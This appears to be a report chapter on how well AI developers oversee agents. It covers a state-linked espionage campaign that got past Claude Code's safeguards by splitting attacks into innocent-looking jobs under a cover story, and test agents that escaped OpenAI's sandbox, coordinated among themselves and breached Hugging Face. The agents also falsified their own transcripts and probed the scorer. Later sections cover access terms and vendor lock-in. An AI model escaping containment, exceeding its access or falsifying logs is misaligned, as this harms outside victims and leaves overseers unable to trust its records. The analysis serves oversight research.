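A developer can hold a full record of an attack and still miss it, so the most useful evidence about oversight comes from cases where something went wrong. Few such cases are public, and most of the facts come from the companies involved. In some cases, spies or criminals misused a product on sale, and in others, agents escaped from a developer's own tests. The escapes show how well the developer contains its agents, but they don't measure how often customers' agents fail.

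### A spying campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors it. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organizations and broke into a handful.

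The operators connected Claude Code to ordinary open-source security tools through MCP and wrote their own software to split each attack into small jobs for separate copies of Claude, track progress and combine the results across sessions. They told Claude they worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing defences. Each job looked innocent by itself, as in the earlier example of the thief with six requests.

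Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. A person stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, such as to approve a break-in or decide which data to take. A careful builder would put approval steps in much the same places, but those steps protect the person giving approval, who in this case was the attacker. Only Anthropic and the victims' own security staff were in a position to intervene.

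Claude's training failed to prevent the campaign. The group's cover story worked until the sustained activity triggered detection. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. In a shorter summary of the case, Anthropic mistakenly gave the rate as thousands per second and corrected it the next day.

Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the authorities and affected organizations. But Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't work out how long it ran before anyone noticed. The bans also couldn't undo the break-ins. Anthropic found signs that the group had handed its access to other teams for longer-term use, and those teams may not have needed Claude.

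Outsiders can't verify the number of break-ins, Claude's share of the work or the link to China, because Anthropic names no victims and publishes no technical indicators, such as network addresses that other companies could look for in their own records. Anthropic also benefits from a story that makes its model look powerful and its security team look alert. But it does disclose some unflattering details. Claude sometimes invented credentials and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its work.

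### What the ban figures show

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About 80% of them had misused Claude Code.

This doesn't show that Claude Code is more dangerous than the plain API. The sample includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, and a long coding session probably leaves more detail than a few API calls. The analysis also doesn't include the number of people who use each product. Within the sample, an account's risk didn't depend on how its user accessed Claude.

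The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second, though the researchers accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. GTG-1002 scored 100 despite using only 30 catalogued attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because its software chained those techniques into a nearly automatic operation. A monitor that only counted suspicious techniques would have rated it about the same as those accounts. Anthropic is now developing ways to detect such chaining, which suggests its earlier monitoring was weak in that area.

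Ban figures can't show what share of attackers were caught, because nobody knows how many went unnoticed. The analysis also doesn't give the time from first misuse to ban.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole an AI API key during a break-in and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain that they compromised. Criminals from the same loose network went from first access to bulk data theft at one software company within hours. At another victim, they used a single stolen token to take full control of its cloud systems in about three hours. If three weeks of access is at all typical, bans come far too late to protect the first victims. It may not be typical, since Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable.

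The same report shows that the GTG-1002 bans did little to deter others. Anthropic improved its classifiers after that campaign but later found similar methods among every class of attacker it investigated. A group it links to Russian espionage used Claude in operations aimed at more than 20 organizations. Anthropic disrupted these operations too, but the group had already stolen large amounts of data, including more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body.

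Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, which have its strictest safeguards. This is encouraging, but Fable had been on sale for less than three months when the report's coverage ended in August, and the finding depends on Anthropic's ability to detect misuse. Attackers can automate their work without Claude Code, because free attack frameworks such as PentAGI now provide much of what GTG-1002 had to build. A developer that restricts its own harness therefore removes only one of the attackers' options, although it can still block their access to its model.

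### The warnings OpenAI missed

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it with some of the usual safeguards off to measure the models' full abilities. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, with some involvement from GPT-5.6 Sol.

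OpenAI invited in two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, 26 August, says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used an account at a second outside service and broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data or products.

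OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. The table combines its technical report with the timeline in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed, but the leaders of the July response didn't learn how significant it was |
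| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocked out a shared internal service | Staff found that agents had taken administrator control, shut the service down and closed the gaps they knew of |
| 7 July | | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
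| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again and attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI didn't detect the attack |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | An alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI investigated, found the link to Hugging Face and stopped the tests |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its involvement |

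Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) opens with the 27 June alert. OpenAI staff investigated the alert and traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board, but let the test continue. Staff saw signs of trouble at least three times before the attack, starting more than six weeks earlier. OpenAI concedes that some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response.

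This incident is the strongest evidence that having access to agents does not amount to overseeing them. OpenAI ran the model, the harness, the sandbox and the network, so it had at least as much access as it has to any customer's hosted agent. Yet Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The 19 July alert concerned an attack on OpenAI itself, and the connection to the Hugging Face break-in emerged only during the investigation that followed.

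This may not apply directly to customers' agents. ExploitGym's tasks involve hacking, so staff may have dismissed the network scan as part of the test. The same scan by a shop's delivery agent would look much stranger. But staff overseeing a hosted runtime have far more agents to watch, and the agents' owners use them for all sorts of work.

OpenAI has since made pausing the default when its staff are unsure. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If an alert suggests that an agent has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A rule like this could well have stopped the test on 27 June. The rule covers training and testing with tools for models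 at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In August OpenAI extended it to all tool use by Astra, which it had not yet released.

The monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the monitored models. A similar system would be a substantial expense for a hosted runtime whose customers pay mainly for tokens. This may be one reason developers promise so little about reading whole sessions.

### Whether the usual safeguards would have worked

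OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the attack. After the incident, it tested how often its models tried to break into systems outside their task during ExploitGym. Codex's normal harness and instructions could cut the rate to less than 1% of what it was under the lighter instructions used for research models. OpenAI also ran its Auto-review feature on some of the recorded runs, and the feature flagged most of the dangerous actions in each.

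If these results hold up, they are the best evidence so far that a developer's harness can make an agent safer. They also suggest that a builder who combines a strong model with a harness it built itself and a few lines of instructions is taking a bigger risk than it may realize.

But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and gives no raw numbers. It changed the harness and the instructions together, so either could account for the improvement. If the improvement came mainly from the instructions, a builder could get most of it by copying a few paragraphs into its own harness. Flagging most of the dangerous actions may have been enough to stop the attack, because the agents needed a long series of them to succeed, but OpenAI hasn't shown this. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check its claims.

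METR found that the agents looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, and discovered one that made a transcript show a different command from the one that ran. This matters for any safeguard based on logs. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately use. These statements are hard to reconcile unless METR and OpenAI examined different copies of the records. Builders should keep a separate record of anything important. If an agent issues refunds, for example, the payment company's own log is better evidence than the agent's transcript.

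Anthropic has had containment failures too. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The tests dated back to April, so the public learned of at least some of the breaches months after they happened.

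These failures seem to be common across the industry. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies. Nobody can calculate failure rates from these incidents without knowing how many tests each company ran, but they show that the companies that know their models best still struggle to contain them.

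### Stopping many agents at once

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it quickly stopped a great deal of activity by pausing its frontier models in research clusters for any run that could execute code. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family was shut down. Six days later, they found another version still running. Even with complete control over its agents, the company needed more than a week to find them all.

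OpenAI's slowdown had little effect on customers. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reports that product work and most deployment continued while OpenAI held back its riskiest training and testing.

OpenAI announced a broader pause in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites. OpenAI stopped the affected run and said it would also pause other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly) for our most capable models".

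Inference means running a model to produce outputs, so the announcement, read literally, would include customers' agents. The press took it to mean a pause in training, and OpenAI's wording leaves it unclear whether any customer's agent stopped.

OpenAI could stop customers' agents by refusing their model calls, wherever the agents ran. Hosting mainly allows a more precise response, such as ending one session without stopping the builder's other agents. This precision matters because developers will be reluctant to use a control that cuts off thousands of paying customers. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organization Apollo Research, similarly argues that companies will be reluctant to pause development, because a company that slows down voluntarily falls behind its competitors.

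Central control also lets one fault affect many agents. In the Hugging Face incident, a shared service gave about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents a way to communicate. A similar flaw in a hosted runtime could expose many customers at once.

Suppose 1,000 builders each run their own agents, and each has a 1% chance of a serious security failure in a given year. On average, ten of them will have one. If a single developer hosts all 1,000 and has a 1% chance of a failure that affects everyone, the average is still ten a year, but most years have none and a bad year has 1,000. A competent developer should have better odds than a typical builder. If it cuts the chance to 0.1%, the average falls to one a year, but a bad year still has 1,000. Ten unrelated failures are also much easier for investigators and insurers to handle than 1,000 in the same week.

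Builders who run their own agents aren't fully independent of each other either, because so many use the same models. In their 2025 AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 products they examined relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. An outage, a price rise or a new version that behaves less safely could therefore affect many products at once. Nine of the 30 let users choose among different companies' models, which helps with outages and price rises but less with safety problems, because somebody has to notice those before switching. However, the concentration also lets evaluators learn a lot about the whole market by studying a few models closely.

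### What developers disclose

The index is also the best survey of what companies tell the public about their agents. Its researchers looked for 45 pieces of information on each of 30 products, using public material up to 31 December 2025 and correspondence with the companies. Eight of the 45 concern safety, evaluation and social impact, and the researchers found nothing for 135 of those 240 entries.

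| Type of product | Number of products | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Business automation platforms | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat products with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |

Frontier model developers disclosed the most about safety. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published agent-specific safety evaluations, in documents called system cards. These covered four products: ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety categories. Across the index, 25 products had no published internal safety results, and 23 had no public information about outside testing.

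This suggests that the public learns more about safety when a model developer makes the finished agent. But the benefit doesn't extend to everything a model developer sells. OpenAI's AgentKit, a set of tools for assembling agents on a visual canvas, offered guardrails mainly as optional modules and came with little information about built-in protections, as did products from Zapier and Salesforce. OpenAI left much of the safety work to the people who built agents with its tools, even though it documented its own agent carefully.

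A blank entry means only that the researchers found no public information, so the company may still have a good safeguard. The researchers didn't test the products, and companies commented substantively on only four of the 30 entries. The index also excludes development frameworks. It ends before Anthropic, Google and OpenAI opened their hosted runtimes, so it can't show whether hosting has improved disclosure.

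Good documentation doesn't prevent misuse either. Claude Code, the tool that GTG-1002 misused, had the most complete safety information in the index.

OpenAI disclosed far more about the Hugging Face incident than companies usually do about their agents. The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for its experiments. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, whereas METR concluded that they broke in mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

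But METR's investigation focused on 7–13 July and excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of the May warnings and the 27 June decision, the most important events for judging its oversight. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. METR acknowledges that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

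A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticized OpenAI for imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent review. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same kind of access and editorial freedom as US transport accident investigators, by law if necessary. METR has proposed a milder step, reported by The Decoder, in which companies would keep systematic records of such incidents and ideally let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. To assess oversight, those researchers would need to interview staff as well as read transcripts, because on 27 June the monitoring tool worked as intended and people decided to let the test continue.

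## Access terms, withdrawn products and the ways out

A developer can refuse model calls from competitors as well as from spies. Few builders will ever lose an account for misuse, but all depend on the developer's prices, contract terms and decisions about which products to keep.

### Claude subscriptions and outside harnesses

API customers pay Anthropic for every token, while subscribers pay a flat monthly fee to use Claude up to a limit. Zed (2026), the maker of a code editor, estimated that agent users got 15 to 30 times as much usage per dollar from a subscription as from the API. At that ratio, a $200 plan covers $3,000 to $6,000 of API use. A harness that can draw on subscriptions is therefore much cheaper for heavy users than one that can't.

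OpenClaw is an open-source agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. It can run all day, takes instructions through apps such as WhatsApp, and works with several companies' models. Many people ran it on a Claude subscription until 4 April 2026, when Anthropic stopped them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026). They could still use OpenClaw with Claude if they paid separately, through "extra usage" billing or an API key. Some said their costs rose 10- to 50-fold. Subscriptions still covered Claude Code. Anthropic gave subscribers a one-off credit worth a month's fee and said it would extend the restriction to all outside harnesses within weeks.

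Anthropic gave capacity as the reason. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said the company had not built its subscriptions for the way these tools use Claude, and was giving priority to customers of its own products and API. This makes economic sense, because a flat fee works only if most subscribers leave much of their allowance unused. People who chat with Claude usually do, but an agent running overnight may use most of it. The Next Web cites an estimate of more than 135,000 running copies of OpenClaw, and puts the API cost of running one copy for a full day at $1,000 to $5,000. That daily cost must be an extreme case, because by Zed's estimate, a copy running at that rate would use up a month's allowance on the $200 plan within a week.

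Steinberger objected that Anthropic had copied popular features into its own closed harness and then moved to "lock out open source". He wasn't neutral, having joined OpenAI seven weeks earlier. But he had a point despite the capacity argument, because a Claude Code user who uses a whole allowance may cost Anthropic just as much as an OpenClaw user. Anthropic could have lowered everyone's limits, though that would have annoyed many more customers. Instead, it made the price depend on whose harness the subscriber used.

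In May, Anthropic announced a further change, to take effect on 15 June. Chat and Claude Code in the terminal would keep the subscription limits. Third-party apps, the Agent SDK and claude -p, a command that runs Claude Code from a script, would instead draw on a monthly credit of $20, $100 or $200, depending on the plan, with usage charged at full API rates. Zed pointed out that its users could avoid this by opening Anthropic's command-line program in a terminal inside the editor. The same harness and model would then cost far less than through Zed's own interface, so the change favoured Anthropic's interface as well as its harness.

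Anthropic paused the change on the day it was due to start. The 15 June notice in its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* states that nothing had changed and that third-party apps still drew on subscription limits. This seems to contradict the April restriction, but "third-party app" here probably means a product such as Zed that runs Claude Code, while the April rule applied to products with their own harness. Zed's account supports this interpretation, since Claude Code inside its editor was still drawing on subscriptions six weeks after the restriction. The notice doesn't mention OpenClaw, so it doesn't show that Anthropic has let OpenClaw users back in.

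On 7 October, Anthropic added monthly API credits to its Max, Ultra and Team plans. The credits cover the Claude API, Managed Agents and the Agent SDK when the subscriber uses an API key from a linked account. OpenClaw users could presumably spend them too. The table shows which terms most likely applied at each date.

| Date in 2026 | Claude Code in the terminal | Third-party apps that run Claude Code | OpenClaw |
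|---|---|---|---|
| Before 4 April | Subscription | Subscription | Subscription |
| From 4 April | Subscription | Subscription | Extra usage or API key |
| Planned for 15 June, then paused | Subscription | Monthly credit, then API rates | Probably the same credit |
| From 15 June | Subscription | Subscription | Probably still extra usage or API key |
| From 7 October | Subscription | Probably still subscription | As before, with API credits on some plans |

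OpenAI and Google also sell their models at API rates to builders with their own harness. Zed named Codex among the agents that work in its editor and said several of those agents still came with subscription plans that subsidized heavy use, but it didn't say which. OpenAI had promised to keep supporting OpenClaw after hiring its author, so it had a commercial reason to be more welcoming than Anthropic. It's risky for builders to rely on such discounts, because a developer can withdraw them within weeks.

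### The closure of Agent Builder

A developer can also withdraw the product a builder has been using. OpenAI launched Agent Builder on 6 October 2025 as part of AgentKit. Users arranged an agent's steps on a visual canvas, which had blocks for guardrails and human approval. In OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025), the customer Ramp says the tool reduced months of work to a couple of hours. On 3 June 2026, less than eight months after the launch, OpenAI announced that it would close Agent Builder. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI spegne Agent Builder* reports that the closure took effect on 30 November, as planned.

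Builders had about 180 days to leave Agent Builder. They could export an agent as code for the Agents SDK, but Infobae's *OpenAI cerrará el 30 de noviembre Agent Builder* (2026) warned that they would have to set up credentials and connections again and retest the agent. Anyone who missed the deadline would lose access to their workflows. ChatKit, the chat window that many builders had put on their websites, remains available, but builders now have to host the agent behind it themselves. A user replying to OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* found hosting manageable for a firm with many clients, because one program can serve them all. The user also warned against moving instructions into OpenAI's store of reusable prompts, which was due to close the same day.

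Builders who don't want to run code can recreate their agents in ChatGPT's Workspace Agents if they have a Business, Enterprise or Edu plan. Thomas, in *OpenAI retire Agent Builder*, reports OpenAI's warning that workflows with a strictly fixed order may transfer badly. A fixed order is often a safeguard. If the old workflow always checked a customer's identity before issuing a refund, an agent that chooses its own steps might skip the check. With the SDK, builders can keep the order in code, but they then have to host and monitor the agent. Either way, OpenAI's decision leaves them with new safety work to finish by a deadline.

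Agent Builder is one of several products that OpenAI has decided to withdraw. OpenAI (2025) gave a year's notice that it would close the Assistants API, an earlier service for building agents, on 26 August 2026. It is also retiring custom GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions and files. enlinea.pe's *ChatGPT* (2026) reports an end date of 11 December 2026, though OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* says timing may vary between plans. Creators can turn a GPT into a plugin, but they then have to share it with its users again.

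Some of this is reasonable. OpenAI closed the Assistants API only once the replacement had the same features, and maintaining old products takes engineers away from fixing current ones. But a builder who chose OpenAI's tools to save time may have to rebuild an agent every year or so. That is a nuisance for a team of programmers and a much bigger problem for the less technical people a visual canvas attracts.

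### The Cursor dispute

In June 2026, SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent, for $60 billion. Cursor had offered OpenAI's models for nearly four years. SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, wanted a coding agent to compete with Codex and Claude Code, according to Fortune (2026). The deal therefore made one of OpenAI's customers part of a direct rival.

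On 28 August, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service. It said that after Musk bought Twitter, Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The contract with Cursor let OpenAI cancel only within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, but it refused to supply future models, including Astra. It said it had "a new level of accountability" for how Astra is used.

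The market research firm IDC read the decision as commercial, arguing in *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the withdrawal "turns model access into a competitive instrument" and strengthens Codex. IDC also notes that developers could have kept using supported OpenAI models in Cursor with their own API keys. If OpenAI was worried about what SpaceX might do with the outputs of OpenAI's models, this left a large gap, because those outputs would still have appeared in an editor that SpaceX controls. But each key would have belonged to a customer with its own account, which OpenAI could close.

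European law offered Cursor's users little help. Cloud customers in the EU have been able to switch providers on two months' notice since September 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026). Nobody has ruled on whether this right covers access to a model through an API. Even if it does, it protects customers who want to leave a provider, and Cursor wanted to keep using OpenAI's models.

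OpenAI never cut off the existing models. On 12 November it extended access without setting a new cutoff date (Clubic, *OpenAI fait volte-face*), and on 2 December it announced a new agreement. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the editor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs, but the companies haven't said what these are. They also haven't disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

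SpaceX was in a good position to negotiate because its own frontier model, Grok 4.5, was already running in the editor, and OpenAI's customers used its product every day. A small company that had built its agent around one developer's model would have had much less bargaining power.

### When a provider gains by disadvantaging rivals

*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) presents a formal model of a company in OpenAI's or Anthropic's position. One provider sells access to its AI model and also offers its own application. Several other firms build competing applications on the same AI model, and consumers choose among them. An application's quality depends partly on the firm's own work and partly on the service it gets from the provider, including speed, reliability, context limits and features.

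The provider first sets the price of API access and decides how good a service to give itself and its rivals. The rivals see these terms and decide whether to enter the market. Those that enter choose how much to invest in their applications and what to charge, and then consumers choose.

Giving rivals worse service moves some of their customers to the provider's own application, but it also drives away rivals who would have paid for API access. The provider favours itself when

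α × m × S × [(1 − S) + s] > p × ρ × η / q

The left side is the gain from winning customers, where α is the share of an application's quality that comes from the provider's service, m is the provider's profit margin on its own application, S is that application's market share, and s is each rival's market share. The right side is the API revenue at risk, where p is the API price, ρ is the probability that a rival enters, q is the quality a rival receives, and η is how strongly rivals' participation responds to quality.

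Suppose a provider could gain 1,000 users, each worth $10 a month, by slowing down rival coding tools, for a total gain of $10,000 a month. If the rivals pay it $100,000 a month for API access and 5% of that business leaves, the provider loses $5,000 a month and still makes a net gain. If 20% leaves, it loses $20,000 a month and would have earned more by treating everyone equally.

Easy switching makes the second outcome more likely. Besanson's η covers rivals that close down, move to another provider, or reroute only part of their traffic. A library such as LiteLLM, which lets a builder change models without rewriting the agent, makes these moves easier and so raises η. The builder benefits even if it never switches, as long as the provider knows that the builder could.

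In a two-period version of the model, the provider treats rivals equally until they have spent money on integration, then lowers quality until staying is only just better than leaving. A builder whose prompts and tools fit only one developer's harness is exposed to this risk.

A higher API price also weakens the incentive, because the provider loses more with each rival that leaves. This makes the OpenClaw restriction look slightly better. A flat-fee subscriber pays Anthropic nothing extra for running more tasks, so Anthropic loses little by making OpenClaw less convenient. The same user is a valuable customer at API rates. The April change may therefore have given Anthropic a better reason to serve outside harnesses well, though at prices that many hobbyists can't afford.

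The model has only one provider, but real builders can choose among at least three. Besanson's numerical results are also unreliable. He estimates that Google would give its own applications service about 0.27 better than its rivals', on a scale from 0 to 1. His formula calculates this gap by subtracting the right side of the condition from the left and dividing by a cost factor, which he sets to 1. With his values for Google (α = 0.8 and m = 0.4), the left side can't exceed 0.16, because market shares can't add up to more than 100%. His ranking of companies depends on these estimates, but the general argument about switching doesn't.

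As of April 2026, Besanson had found no public evidence that Anthropic favoured Claude Code over rival tools that use its API. He suggests testing for such favouritism by comparing Claude Code's speed, context limits and features with those of equivalent outside tools.

### Four ways to depend less on one developer

Open standards help less than builders might hope. MCP lets a builder connect the same tool to different agents, but *Going Headless?* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) argues that the builder's economic position may not be as portable, because whoever runs the agent people use can still copy the tool's functions, make the agent prefer other tools, or learn from how people use the tool. Steinberger described the same risk for a harness when he complained about copied features.

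A builder can become more independent by replacing the harness, the runtime or the model. The table shows which safeguards the builder would keep or lose.

| Way out | What the builder gains | Safeguards that remain | Safeguards left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open harness with one developer's model | Control over updates and features | Trained refusals, classifiers and account bans | The developer's own permission system, vault and session log |
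| Framework that accepts several models | A replacement if one model becomes unavailable | Those of whichever developer answers each call | The same, plus one developer's ability to stop the whole agent |
| Cloud platform open to many models | A replacement model without having to run servers | The model's own safeguards, plus the cloud's isolation, vault and logs | The model developer's harness and its record of the session |
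| Model run on the builder's machines | A model that nobody can withdraw | Trained refusals, unless someone removes them | Classifiers, account bans and restricted access |

**An open harness** can be as safe as the model developer's. A careful builder can add approval steps and keep their own logs, but they also have to build or find a replacement for features such as Codex's Auto-review. A hobbyist who installs OpenClaw over a weekend is unlikely to do that work.

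**A framework that supports several models** makes it easier to switch developers, but it also makes access terms harder to enforce. If OpenAI bans an agent that can also call Claude and Gemini, the agent may keep running on those models. Each developer also sees only the calls to its own model, so each may have too little information to recognize an attack spread across all three.

A builder who moves to **a cloud platform** gives up the least. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore runs agents built with any framework, using models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore (Preview) FAQs*, it isolates every session, stores access tokens in a vault, and records what an agent does in its browser for later replay. A builder can therefore change models and keep the same protections. But the builder then depends on Amazon, which also sells its own models.

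**Running a model locally** gives a builder the most independence but means giving up the most services and safeguards. Zed's editor, for example, can run local models through a program called Ollama. No company can raise the price of a copy on the builder's own computer or take it away, but no company can stop the agent if it starts attacking someone, either. This setup suits a shop that wants to summarize delivery notes in private, as well as a criminal whose Anthropic account has been closed.

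These ways out work only if the builder prepares them in advance. The Agent Builder closure suggests that a builder should keep instructions, tool definitions and test cases in its own files from the start. The builder should also run those tests on a second model now and then, because an agent that works well on Claude may make different mistakes on GPT.

### Can safety exclusions be kept apart from commercial ones?

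If builders can easily leave a developer's platform, the developer has less power both to exploit them and to stop dangerous builders. Anyone who wants developers to police agents therefore has to trust them with power they could also use against competitors.

The two uses may be separable. If a developer bans an account for breaking into computers, an outside reviewer could check the evidence of what the account did. The developer could also publish its criteria in advance and apply them to its own products. Besanson accepts that limiting a dangerous model to selected partners can benefit society, even though it also gives the provider an advantage that rivals can't erode. His proposed rules would presume such a programme legitimate if it meets conditions set in advance. Developers also don't always use safety as an excuse for restricting access. Anthropic gave capacity as its reason for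 restricting OpenClaw, and people could judge the decision on those terms.

The Cursor dispute shows why it is hard in practice to separate distrust from competitive interest as motives. OpenAI had real grounds to distrust Musk's companies, and withholding Astra from Cursor also helped Codex, but neither fact establishes why OpenAI acted. One test is whether OpenAI would have treated a non-competitor with the same record the same way. Outsiders can't answer that, because the relevant contracts are private and no such company exists for comparison.

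Published criteria can't remove the problem either. Attackers study the rules, so a developer needs some freedom to act on suspicion and keep its evidence secret, but that freedom would also let it disguise a commercial decision. An independent reviewer with access to the confidential evidence could limit this, at least for decisions about large customers and competitors, which are few enough to examine individually. No independent reviewer examined OpenAI's notice to Cursor.

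Commercial interests can also push a developer to readmit a customer it should keep out. Clubic relays speculation from TechCrunch that OpenAI didn't want to turn away a popular coding tool while trying to raise its revenue before a stock market listing. OpenAI may have solved the problem it described in August if the new protections are strong, but if they are weak, it gave SpaceX its most capable model despite doubts it had published three months earlier.

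## Whether hosted agents replace other agents or add to them

If the shop moves its delivery agent from its own server to a hosted runtime, the number of agents stays the same, and that agent gains the developer's vault and session log. But if the shop had no agent and starts one only because hosting made it easy, there is one more agent that can go wrong, though it may be safer than one the shop would have built itself.

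Hosting therefore lowers total risk if most hosted agents would otherwise have run elsewhere, but it can raise total risk if most of them would not otherwise have existed.

### How many agents have to be replacements

The numbers here are only an illustration, because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose there are N agents and model developers host a share h of them. Give each agent that runs elsewhere a risk of 1 and each hosted agent a risk of r, so that r = 0.5 means a hosted agent is half as risky. Total risk is then

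N × [(1 − h) + r × h]

With 1,000 agents, 100 of them hosted, and r = 0.5, the total is 900 + 50 = 950.

Now let the hosted share rise from h0 to h1 while the number of agents grows by a factor g. Total risk falls only if

g < [1 − (1 − r) × h0] / [1 − (1 − r) × h1]

If the hosted share rises from 10% to 60% and r = 0.5, the limit is 0.95 / 0.70, or about 1.36, so risk falls only if the number of agents grows by less than about 36%. If r = 0.1, the limit is 0.91 / 0.46, or about 1.98, so the number of agents can nearly double without raising risk. The table gives the limit for other cases, all starting from a hosted share of 10%.

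| Risk of a hosted agent (r) | Hosted share rises to 30% | To 60% | To 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 1.98 | 9.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.36 | 1.90 |
| 0.9 | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.10 |

If no existing agent moves and all the growth comes from new hosted agents, the total always rises, because each new agent adds r to it and nothing is subtracted. In the example, 900 agents run elsewhere. For these to make up only 40% of all agents, there must be 2,250 agents, 2.25 times as many as before. That is above the limit for any r greater than zero.

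Put more simply, hosting lowers total risk only if the share of new hosted agents that replace agents elsewhere is greater than r. Each new hosted agent adds r to total risk, and each one that replaces another agent also removes 1. If hosted agents are half as risky as others, more than half of the new ones must be replacements, and if they are a tenth as risky, more than a tenth must be.

Hosting may also just let a firm launch an agent sooner. Suppose hosting lets a firm launch an agent in January instead of June. The agent is an addition for the first five months and a replacement after that. If r = 0.5, the lower risk takes another five months to make up for the early start. If r = 0.1, it takes a little over two weeks.

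To judge the effect of hosting, g has to be measured against the number of agents there would have been without it. Growth in agents from one year to the next shows whether total risk has gone up, but agents would have multiplied without hosting too, because models have improved. Total risk can therefore rise in a year even if hosting kept it lower than it would otherwise have been.

### What the model leaves out

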